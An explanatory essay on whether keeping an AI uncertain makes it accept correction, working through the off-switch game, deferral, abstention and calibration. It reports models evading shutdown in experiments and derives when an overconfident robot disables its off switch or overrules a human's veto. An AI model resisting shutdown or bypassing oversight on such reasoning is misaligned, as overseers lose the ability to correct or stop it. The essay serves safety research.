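# Uncertainty-based corrigibility when optimization makes an agent confidently wrong

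## What are these schemes, and what must the agent be uncertain about?

An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist or evade correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Several proposals try to make a system corrigible by keeping it uncertain whether it has the right objective or the right answer, which gives it a reason to leave the decision to a person. Some of these proposals come from AI safety theory, where an "agent" is usually an idealized maximizer of expected utility. Others come from machine learning, where the agent is a classifier or a language model with a confidence score attached. All of them work only if the system is uncertain when it is wrong, and search and training can both remove that uncertainty.

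### Why a machine might resist the switch

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term and gave it four parts. A corrigible agent tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it tends to repair it or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so anything it builds must be corrigible too.

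By default, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value of some utility function U, a numerical score on outcomes, has reason to resist being switched off or modified. For almost any U, even one that doesn't mention survival, the agent will achieve more of U if it keeps running and if nobody replaces U with another utility function, U*. This holds even if the agent works out that its programmers meant to install U* all along, because it still rates the change using U. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists self-preservation and goal-preservation among the instrumental goals that agents with very different end goals tend to share.

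An obvious repair is to reward the agent for shutting down. Soares and his co-authors set five conditions for such a utility function. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. If the reward is fixed, the agent will go out of its way to prevent the press when the reward is too low, and to cause it when the reward is too high, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. A correction term can make the agent's utility the same whether or not the button is pressed, which removes both incentives. But an agent that is indifferent to the button will make no effort, however small, to ensure that the machinery it builds responds to the button.

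How much of this applies to real systems is in dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, so survival can serve one goal without serving the whole set. He also reviews the leading experiment, in which Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen language models, partway through a list of math problems, that their next request would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models evaded it 88% to 95% of the time. A plain instruction to comply cut that to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. These results are weak evidence of a general drive to survive. The argument about U still stands as a claim about maximizers with a fixed goal. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, derives an incentive against human override for agents that treat their objective as settled. He grants that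 an agent truly uncertain of its objective prefers to defer, if its uncertainty is calibrated and the human is rational enough.

### One rule in three settings

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to exploit that reversal. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human, who may veto it. The model is an assistance game, meaning that the robot and the human share one payoff, the human's utility, which the robot must learn. The robot has only a probability distribution over that utility. Waiting is better than acting when the robot's belief gives enough weight to the possibility that the action is harmful and the human is good enough at catching harm.

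Deferral to an expert is the machine-learning counterpart. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) consider a classifier that can either label a case or pass it to a person. If all mistakes are equally bad, the classifier should pass the case on whenever the probability that its top label is correct is no higher than the probability that the expert is right. For example, a model that is 80% sure a chest X-ray shows pneumonia should defer to a radiologist who gets such images right 85% of the time.

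Abstention needs no expert. In a formulation that goes back to Chow (1970), declining to answer carries a fixed penalty c, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and the system should answer only if it is at least 1 − c confident. If c is 0.1, it must be at least 90% confident. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the language-model version, where the model declines if its confidence in a response falls below a threshold, or if the question has no answer or conflicts with human values.

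Put side by side, the schemes share a form. Write u(x) for the agent's own measure of its uncertainty in case x, and θ for a threshold:

$$\text{hand over control if } u(x) \ge \theta, \text{ otherwise act.}$$

| Scheme | What the agent estimates | What sets the threshold | Who decides after the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | How good or bad the action is for the human | How good the action looks, and how error-prone the human is | The human, by allowing or vetoing |
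| Deferral | The chance that its top label is right | The expert's chance of being right | The expert |
| Abstention | The chance that its answer is right | The cost of giving no answer | The user, left without an answer |

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) groups deferral and abstention as "selective action policies", and the off-switch game also fits this class. The schemes differ in how they bind the agent. In the off-switch game, the robot waits because waiting scores better on its own objective. This presupposes that the robot already aims at the human's utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls giving an agent that aim "a difficult open problem". An abstention rule can instead be a few lines of code outside the model that compare a number with a threshold, so it applies whatever the model is aiming at.

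Either way, the agent supplies u(x). The rule grants autonomy when u(x) is low, without checking whether it should be low. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors themselves warned designers that an agent overconfident in its evaluations will be hard to correct, and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

### What people want, and whether the answer is right

The schemes also differ in what the agent is uncertain about, which the table doesn't show. In the off-switch game, the robot is unsure what the human wants. In the other two schemes, the system is typically unsure whether its answer is correct, and everyone agrees on what counts as correct.

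A shopping assistant can have both problems at once. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a user who writes "find me a shirt" with no size or color. The agent's confidence could be low because the shop has many similar shirts or because the request is missing something, and a single confidence score doesn't distinguish the two. Matsnev had agents built on five language models report two numbers at every step, one for confidence in the next action and one for uncertainty about the request, and had the agent ask the user for clarification whenever that uncertainty reached a threshold. On household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified, the two-number prompt raised the agents' F1 score for asking at the right times by 73% over a prompt that asked for only one. (F1 combines the share of questions that were warranted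 with the share of unclear tasks that the agent caught.) The right response also depends on the source of the uncertainty. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) recommends consulting the user when a model's candidate answers vary because the question has several readings, and abstaining when they vary because the model is making up facts.

Most of the theory concerns uncertainty about human objectives, which *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes is what assistance games mainly formalize. Most of the experiments concern uncertainty about facts, because researchers have answer keys for trivia and mathematics but not for human wishes. It is therefore an inference that a robot would be overconfident about its owner's wishes because a language model is overconfident about facts. The inference may be a good one, since the same kind of network and training could produce both errors,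 but it needs its own evidence.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a little evidence on whether a lesson about one kind of doubt carries over to another. It searched two small models, of three and four billion parameters, for directions in their internal activity that control whether the model abstains. It found a direction for each of ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and conflicts with human values, and the three overlapped only in part. Partial overlap in models this small is consistent with the lesson either carrying over or failing to. An ambiguous question is also a small, local case of not knowing what somebody wants, which is narrower than doubting one's whole objective.

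An agent can also be uncertain about the wrong part of its objective. Soares and his co-authors imagined an agent told to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect to steer it by voicing their dissatisfaction. The agent is uncertain what satisfies people, so it would study whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it is certain that it should maximize satisfaction, so they expected it to resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. For an off-switch argument to help here, the agent must also doubt the rule it uses to judge from evidence what is good.

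### When is a confidence level the right one?

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence, and updates it to a posterior, the probabilities it assigns afterwards. Suppose a robot gives a prior of 0.3 to the hypothesis that its plan would upset its owner, and the owner then frowns, which is twice as likely if the plan is upsetting as if it isn't. The posterior is (0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1), or about 0.46. If the prior had been zero, the posterior would also be zero, however many times the owner frowned.

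Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that evidence could reduce, while aleatoric uncertainty is the noise that remains however much one learns. The boundary between them depends on how epistemic uncertainty is defined. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no process down to two hypotheses: it always comes out yes, or it always comes out no. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement among the surviving hypotheses, but close to its minimum if defined as the number of them. A third definition uses the case's distance from the training data, which the example doesn't give. The rule "hand over when epistemic uncertainty is high" therefore doesn't settle when the machine will hand over unless the designer also specifies which definition to use.

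Calibration can be tested without settling that argument. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that the claims it holds at 80% are true 80% of the time. As Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, states it, for every confidence level c,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

The common summary measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

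$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and we sort the answers into two bins, one for confidence below 50% and one for the rest. The lower bin holds 60 answers, 24 of them right, with an average confidence of 0.40. Its accuracy is also 0.40, so the gap is zero. The upper bin holds 40 answers, 30 of them right, with an average confidence of 0.95. Its accuracy is 0.75, so the gap is 0.20. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08.

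That figure is misleadingly low for a handover rule. A rule that lets the model act alone above 50% confidence uses only the upper bin, where the error is 0.20. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) also defines a maximum calibration error for high-risk uses, the largest gap in any bin, which is more relevant here. Even a perfect ECE of zero can mislead. In Pavlovic's example, a model is shown ten pictures, seven of them cats, and labels every one "cat" with 70% confidence. Its ECE is zero, but because its confidence never varies, a threshold would hand over all ten pictures or none. These schemes need confidence that is calibrated and also separates the bad cases from the good.

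Both measures describe only the inputs they were computed on. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A model that is calibrated on its training inputs can be badly overconfident after such a shift. The shift can happen because the world changes or because an agent chooses actions unlike any in its training data.

### Errors that search and training favor

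Overconfidence is miscalibration in which confidence exceeds accuracy. Some of it is accidental. If an agent's confidence is the correct value plus random noise, it will be too high in some cases and too low in others, so across many dangerous cases, a good share will still trigger the threshold. Optimized miscalibration is overconfidence that arises because search or training favors it, and its errors are concentrated in the cases the threshold was meant to catch.

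Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans to choose from. Ten are harmful, and its uncertainty check flags nine of them. If the agent picks a plan at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the harmful plan that the check missed. But suppose it picks the highest-scoring unflagged plan, and the scorer overrates the missed plan enough to rank it first, for the same reason the check missed it. The agent will then pick the harmful plan every time, even though the check is as accurate as before.

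One source of such errors is misspecification, where the truth lies outside everything the agent considers possible. Evidence cannot then lead the agent to the truth. Learning still shifts probability toward whichever wrong hypothesis fits best, and the agent's confidence can grow with every observation. A household robot whose hypotheses about its owner concern only speed and cost may become very sure that speed matters, and dismiss a complaint about noise as human error. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, note that agents in assistance games may ignore instructions if their prior is inaccurate or the human is less than rational. Misspecification starts as an ordinary design fault. It is relevant here because learning entrenches it, and because a planner that searches for high expected utility tends to choose actions whose value the faulty model overestimates.

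An agent that chooses the option with the highest of many noisy estimates, and takes that estimate at face value, will be overconfident about its choice even if its model has no fault and every estimate is unbiased. That option is more likely than the others to be overestimated, and the more options the agent compares, the larger the overestimate it should expect.

Training can also reward confidence directly. If a grader gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining, so training on that grade pushes a model toward guessing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models can often recognize an ambiguous question when prompted to analyze it, but rarely ask for clarification when prompted to answer it. The paper calls for training that rewards expressing uncertainty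 as well as accuracy. In that case, the model has some internal sign of doubt that doesn't affect its behavior, which is a different fault from having no doubt and perhaps easier to fix.

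## Why would uncertainty make an agent accept being switched off?

In the off-switch game, the robot chooses actions by expected utility, so doubt about the utility changes what it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the robot disable its own off switch and worked out when it would prefer to leave the switch alone.

### Moves and payoffs

The robot moves first. It is considering an action a, whose value to the human is U. If the robot acts at once, it bypasses the human, for instance by disabling the switch. The action is worth U whether or not the robot bypasses the human, and an inactive robot is worth 0.

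| Robot's move | If the human would press the switch | If the human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows U but can't write it down as a specification, so the robot has to rely on its probability distribution over U. U is the value of one particular action, so the robot may be unsure of it even if it knows the human's tastes perfectly. For example, it may know that the human hates noise but not that there is a building site next to the hotel.

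An agent that can't learn anything more about its reward function can replace the distribution with its average and behave exactly as before. For example, it can treat an action worth 60 or −40 with equal probability as worth 10. The off switch gives the robot a reason to wait only if the human is more likely to press it when the action is bad. If presses came at random, so that the robot got to proceed with probability p whatever the value of U, waiting would be worth p times the average of U, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off.

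Write π(U) for the probability that the human lets the action go ahead when its value is U. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

If Δ is positive, the robot strictly prefers to leave the decision to the human. If Δ is negative and it expects the action to be bad, it switches itself off. The robot is dangerous only when Δ is negative and it expects the action to be good, because it then bypasses the human.

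### The proof for a rational human

Theorem 1 assumes the human is rational, meaning they let the action go ahead exactly when U is zero or more. The proof makes two comparisons.

Waiting and acting have different results only when the human presses the switch, which happens when U is negative. In those cases acting yields U and waiting yields 0, so waiting avoids the whole loss. The expected gain from waiting is E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0).

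Waiting gains U over switching off when the human approves, and otherwise the two have the same result. The average gain is E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0).

Since Δ measures waiting against the better of the two alternatives, it equals the smaller of these two advantages:

$$\Delta = \min\bigl\{\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0)\bigr\}$$

Neither quantity can be negative, so Δ is never negative. If the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both quantities are positive, and so is Δ. The proof doesn't require a bell-shaped belief, and even a robot that is 99.9% sure of its plan strictly prefers to wait, though perhaps by very little.

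Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives an example with numbers. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book its owner, Harriet, into an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking's net value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth the midpoint, 10, which beats doing nothing. So a robot with only those two options would book, and accept a 40% risk of making her unhappy. If it asks first, there is a 60% chance that she agrees, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses:

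$$0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 0 = 18$$

Asking therefore has an expected value 8 higher than booking. The formula for Δ gives the same answer. The bad cases have a probability of 0.4 and an average value of −20, so Harriet's veto avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 = 8.

If the range ran from −60 to 40 instead, booking would be worth −10, and a robot acting alone would not book. Asking would still be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, because Harriet might say yes to a booking that the robot would otherwise have abandoned.

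*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) reworks the example with a more confident robot, which believes the booking's value to Harriet lies between −10 and 90 and is 90% sure she will like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the robot still asks, but the margin has fallen from 8 to 0.5. If the interruption itself is worth −1 to Harriet, the first robot should ask and the second should not. Russell discusses the downside of interruptions and thinks the robot ought to behave this way. He adds that an owner who is grumpy about interruptions shouldn't be surprised if the robot occasionally does things she dislikes.

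### The veto as information

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors call this reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information. In the version that Neth sets out, due to the statistician I. J. Good (1967), an agent can choose an option f now, or first learn which of several pieces of evidence E is true and then choose:

$$\sum_{E} P(E)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[f]$$

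The agent can always ignore what it learns and pick the option it would have picked anyway, so by its own estimate learning can't hurt. Learning helps if some possible evidence would change the choice. In the hotel example, the evidence is Harriet's yes or no, and the options are booking and doing nothing. If Harriet is rational, her answer is as useful to the robot as knowing U exactly, because the robot needs only the sign of U to choose correctly.

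Good's theorem assumes that the evidence is free, that the agent maximizes expected utility, and that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes's rule. Neth doubts that real agents will meet the last two conditions. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or replace single probabilities with ranges, and an agent that follows them will sometimes refuse free information. Designers might want such an agent because it is cautious. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic robot should allow that it might update wrongly, and Good's guarantee can then fail. These points count against Russell's hope of a proof that machines will defer, but Neth doesn't estimate how often a robot would refuse to defer in practice.

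Deferring also differs from learning, because a robot that defers carries out the human's decision, while one that only learns from it can still choose its own action. If the human is rational, this makes no difference, since the robot would choose to obey anyway. If the human's signals can mislead, the robot may choose to hear the decision without committing to follow it.

### When the human makes mistakes

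If the robot is certain of U and the human is rational, Δ is exactly zero, because the robot already knows what the human will decide. If the human sometimes errs about this action, Δ is negative. For example, a robot that is sure its action is worth 10 and expects a mistaken veto 1% of the time loses 0.1 on average by waiting for the human. A robot that is certain of U therefore gains nothing by keeping its off switch, and any chance of such an error gives it a reason to remove the switch.

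Sometimes we'd want an agent that is sure of its objective to keep running even when a person tries to switch it off. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al.) gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is sure that it should drive there safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

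Most people fall somewhere between the toddler and a perfect judge. Theorem 2 covers a noisily rational human, who errs mainly when little is at stake:

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows she comes closer to flipping a coin. If β is 10, she lets through an action worth −5 about 38% of the time and an action worth −50 less than 1% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the robot's belief about U is Gaussian, a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

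$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

where π′ is the slope of the approval curve and C is the event that the human corrects the robot, meaning that she overrides its best guess.

The derivation rests on a standard identity for a Gaussian variable:

$$\mathbb{E}[U f(U)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[f(U)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(U)]$$

Replacing f with π gives the value of waiting. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from the value of waiting leaves the σ² term minus μ times the probability that the human presses the switch. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, so the difference is the σ² term minus |μ| times the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. In both cases, the probability is the chance that the human corrects the agent's choice.

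The second term, |μ| Pr(C), is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections were unrelated to U. The first term is what it gains because corrections depend on U. The slope π′ measures how much more likely the human is to approve when the action gets slightly better. The factor σ² appears because a responsive human is more useful to a robot that is less certain about U. For the noisily rational human, the average slope equals the average of π(1 − π), divided by β. It is therefore low if she approves or rejects almost at random, or if the robot can predict her answer almost perfectly. If the average slope were negative, so that she tended to approve worse actions more readily, the robot would never wait.

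The same identity holds for other smooth approval curves, so we can show how the terms trade off using one that makes the arithmetic exact. Suppose the human perceives U with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 10, and approves the action if the value she perceives is positive. The robot's best guess is that the action is worth 10.

| Robot's σ | Its probability that the action is harmful | First term (gain) | Second term (loss) | Δ with this human | Δ with a perfect human |
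|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 16% | 2.2 | 2.4 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.6 | 1.9 | −1.3 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |

With a perfect human, Δ shrinks to zero as σ does. All of the gain comes from cases where the robot's best guess has the wrong sign, and those cases disappear as its belief narrows around 10. Halving σ from 10 to 5 cuts Δ about twentyfold. If the best guess were zero, Δ would fall only in proportion to σ but would still reach zero.

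With the error-prone human, Δ falls below zero as σ shrinks. The gain from waiting vanishes along with σ², but the loss remains because she still sometimes vetoes a good action. Once σ drops below about 10.7, the robot acts without waiting for her. At that point, it still assigns a 17% chance to doing harm.

"The Off-Switch Game" computes Δ, the robot's incentive to let a human switch it off, from the robot's belief about the value of its action, not from the true value. If σ, the robot's uncertainty about that value, is small, the incentive disappears whether the robot knows a lot or is confident by mistake.

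### What extra uncertainty costs

If a larger σ makes the robot more willing to wait, a designer might program it to be very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors examined this option in a model where a designer builds a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows how U varies across customers, perhaps from market research, and the robot will receive a noisy observation of its customer's U. The designer can program the robot to treat that observation as noisier than it is, which keeps the robot's belief wide and raises Δ.

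Too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful to the customer. The average utility the robot produced peaked when the spread of its belief matched that of the correct Bayesian posterior. Beyond that point, more uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The number of options matters because a veto can stop a bad action without supplying a good one. Suppose the assistant must propose one of twenty hotels, and Harriet has mentioned that she likes quiet places. If it gives her remark almost no weight, its proposal will be little better than a random pick. She can reject the proposal, but then she has no hotel. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors concluded that creating incentives for oversight is likely to become harder as a machine's decisions become more complex.

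"The Off-Switch Game" warns designers about overconfident and underconfident agents in Remark 2, which rests on this trade-off. The dependence on calibration has therefore been known since the game was introduced. The basic model assumes calibration by setting the robot's belief equal to the distribution from which U is drawn, and the paper leaves the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

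An overconfident robot is both less safe and less useful than a calibrated one, so even a designer who cares only about usefulness has a reason to make it less confident until it is calibrated. Extra doubt beyond that point provides a safety margin but makes the robot less useful to the customer.

### Later versions of the game

Gaussian beliefs and this particular pattern of human error are mathematical conveniences. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both and showed that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers. Let p be the probability that the action is good, g its average value if it is good, and h the average harm if it is bad. Let r₁ be the chance that the human correctly approves a good action, and r₂ the chance that she correctly vetoes a bad one. Acting beats waiting when

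$$p\,(1-r_1)\,g \;>\; (1-p)\,r_2\,h$$

The condition printed in the paper contains an error; this version follows from the expected values in its proof. The left side is the value the robot expects to lose to mistaken vetoes, and the right side is the harm it expects correct vetoes to prevent. In Russell's hotel example, p is 0.6, g is 30 and h is 20. If Harriet gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the expected loss from mistaken vetoes is 1.8 and the expected harm prevented by correct ones is 7.2, so the robot should ask. It should ask as long as her error rate is below about 31%.

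The rule also distinguishes two kinds of overconfidence. A robot can underestimate the probability of harm, or it can estimate the probability correctly but underestimate how bad the harm would be. Either mistake makes the rule's right side smaller, so the robot is more likely to act alone.

Wängberg and his co-authors kept both players rational by representing human error as a random flip of the human's utility function, so that she sometimes tries to get the worst outcome. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find such a person counterintuitive. But with only two options, a wrong choice is always the worse one, whether it comes from a mistake or a flipped utility function, so this objection doesn't change the decision rule. The three also object that the robot in that version never learns the human's preferences. This second objection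 matters more, since in an assistance game the robot's uncertainty is supposed to be what remains after it has learned from human behavior.

In their own version, the human first sends the robot a record of her choices, in their example between risottos made with different amounts of butter. The robot infers her taste using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a curve with an error band at every point. It then decides whether to cook a new recipe, keep the old one or defer. The human is either rational or boundedly rational, which here means she may choose wrongly between options she finds hard to tell apart.

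| | Robot has no uncertainty | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human is rational | Deferring is never worse than the alternatives | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human is boundedly rational | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal only if its expected value is highest |

A robot must be uncertain to defer to a boundedly rational human, but uncertainty alone isn't enough. If every message burdens the human, a robot without uncertainty won't defer even when the human is rational.

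They tested the result on 1,000 simulated humans, each of whom gave the robot 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's taste, as a standard neural network does, never deferred. Three other robots kept different approximations of the full posterior and made similar decisions. The paper concludes that being approximately Bayesian is better than ignoring uncertainty entirely.

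That is a fair reading for a robot whose error bands are roughly right. The simulation gives little evidence about a robot whose bands are too narrow, because the simulated tastes came from a Gaussian process, the kind of model the robots used to learn them. The paper acknowledges that robot and human are unlikely to share a correct prior in real applications. It also points out that the left column of the table doesn't require the robot's certainty to be justified. A robot with a point estimate behaves the same way whether the estimate is right or wrong.

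Developers often train language models on judgments from people who must say which of two answers is better, even if they find the two incomparable. Such a person may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. A follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), proves that she will look boundedly rational to the robot, however sensible she is. A forced choice can therefore move a rational human from the top row of the table to the bottom one, where the robot may decide that her judgment isn't worth waiting for. The paper's remedy is to let people say that they can't rank the options.

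These versions keep some of the game's simplifications. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) observes that the original covers a single decision, and that the usual assistance game leaves out what the machine knows about the world that the human doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors identified another limitation of their model, in which the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide whether to act. Clark concludes that deference depends on the information architecture as well as on calibration.

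## What happens when the agent is confident and wrong?

In the off-switch game, the robot uses its own beliefs about the action to work out the value of waiting. If those beliefs are wrong, it misjudges both the action and whether it needs to ask about it.

Suppose the value to Harriet of the hotel booking in Russell's example is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, but the robot believes the range is −10 to 90. Suppose also that Harriet gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. By the robot's figures, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 38.45, so it books. By the correct figures, booking is worth 10 and asking is worth 16.7. The robot expects skipping the question to leave Harriet 1.55 better off, but it leaves her 6.7 worse off on average.

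The same robot would have asked if Harriet never erred, because under Theorem 1 any belief that gives harm some probability is enough to make it ask. If she can err, the robot has to weigh its confidence in itself against its confidence in her, and it may be wrong about both.

### How much human error will a robot tolerate?

Neth starts with the robot that believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90, and supposes that Harriet has a small probability ε of saying no to a hotel she would like, and the same probability of saying yes to one she would dislike. Once ε exceeds about 1.2%, the robot maximizes expected utility by booking without asking.

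Neth works out the threshold for this one belief, but we can derive the general rule in a few lines. Let U⁺ be the benefit of the action, counted as zero when the action is harmful, and let U⁻ be the size of the harm, counted as zero when the action is good. The two options are then worth:

$$\text{act: } \mathbb{E}[U^+] - \mathbb{E}[U^-] \qquad\qquad \text{defer: } (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[U^+] - \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[U^-]$$

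Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from deferring, E[U⁻] − ε E|U|. If acting is better than switching off, the robot therefore defers only if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\mathbb{E}[U^-]}{\mathbb{E}|U|}$$

This is the decision rule of Wängberg and colleagues in the special case where mistaken vetoes and mistaken approvals are equally likely. For a uniform belief from −b to c, the threshold is b²/(b² + c²).

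| Robot's belief about the booking | Probability of harm | E[U⁻] | E\|U\| | Highest error rate at which it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 8 | 26 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 0.5 | 41 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 0.005 | 49 | 0.01% |

A robot that is 99% sure of its plan will ask a person only if that person is wrong less than about once in 10,000 times. This error threshold falls roughly with the square of the probability of harm, because shifting the range of values the robot considers possible upward makes harm both rarer and milder. The threshold falls even faster if the robot's belief is bell-shaped. It is about 7% when the robot's best guess is one standard deviation above zero, 0.4% at two, and 0.01% at three.

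The size of the possible harm matters as well as its probability. If the action would do either 1 unit of good or 1 unit of harm, the threshold equals the robot's probability of being wrong, so the robot asks Harriet when it expects her to err less often than it does. A classifier that can pass cases to an expert uses the same comparison. If the robot is instead 99% sure of gaining 1 but sees a 1% chance of losing 50, the threshold rises from 1% to 34%. A confident robot may therefore still ask about a dangerous plan, provided it gives the danger some probability.

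The robot's reluctance to ask comes almost entirely from mistaken vetoes. In Neth's example, suppose Harriet never refuses a hotel she would like, but is so polite that she accepts half of those she would dislike. The robot should still ask her, because every refusal rules out a hotel she would dislike. If instead she refuses 2% of the hotels she would like, asking isn't worth it, however reliably she refuses the bad ones.

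Neth also works out what happens if the robot can hear Harriet's answer and then decide for itself. With ε at 2%, committing to follow her answer is worth slightly less than 40, while listening and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because the robot books whatever she says. If she refuses, the robot puts the chance that she really dislikes the hotel at about 84%. It still books, because it expects to gain her 45 if the refusal was a mistake and to lose her only 5 if it wasn't, which makes booking worth 2.8 on average by its estimate.

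### Is the robot right to overrule her?

Neth lists several reasons a robot could have to think an answer is misleading: a noisy channel could turn "yes" into "no", people could lie about their preferences or deceive themselves, or they could send false signals for strategic reasons. Engineers can perhaps fix the channel, but the other causes are harder to remove. An agent that assigned them zero probability would do badly at tasks such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

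*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the human and the AI agent different information, and finds that the agent sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play even when the human is perfectly rational. For example, the human might sensibly refuse an expensive hotel because she doesn't know that the cheap one has flooded. A robot that knew about the flood would discount her refusal, but so would a robot that wrongly believed there had been one. The paper also finds that adding a limited communication channel can make the agent defer less, although more communication never lowers their expected shared payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted the opposite danger, that even a robot that knows the human's utility function exactly may choose something disastrous if it lacks a fact that she has.

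One reply to Neth is that a robot with good reason to doubt the signal shouldn't defer to it. Neth accepts this if the robot's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch argument was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, since a robot that always defers can be corrected later. If the robot defers only under some priors, the designers need a good prior over preferences, which is presumably as hard to write down as a good reward function. This problem is more serious than the 1.2% threshold, which comes from one particular belief.

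Neth's high-stakes example, borrowed from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that is confident in the plan and has some doubt about whether it can learn what people want might go ahead without asking. This is less likely if the robot gives even a small probability to people intensely hating the color, because E[U⁻] is then large and the robot will tolerate a lot of human error. It won't tolerate as much if it regards the color as a minor side effect.

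Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is a credible signal that something is wrong, so the agent should raise its credence in rare, catastrophic outcomes. Because catastrophes are so bad, many agents that care about human preferences would then want to shut down. Even a small increase in probability can be enough. Suppose a robot thinks its plan is worth 20 if it goes well, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe worth −100,000. The plan is then worth about 10 on average. People would certainly ask the robot to stop in the catastrophic case, and would ask by mistake 5% of the time otherwise. A request raises the probability of catastrophe to only about 0.2%, but the expected loss from catastrophe is then about 200, which outweighs the possible gain of 20, so the robot should stop.

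This works only because the robot had the catastrophe among its hypotheses. Otherwise it would have put every request down to the 5%.

Neth argues that even one such failure could be irreversible, and that misleading signals are common enough to put the burden of proof on those who expect deference. He sees a dilemma for "provably beneficial" AI, because the strong assumptions about the agent that yield interesting guarantees may not hold for real systems, while weaker assumptions that hold more widely prove little. He allows that a robot might still defer most of the time, so uncertainty could remain useful as one safeguard among several.

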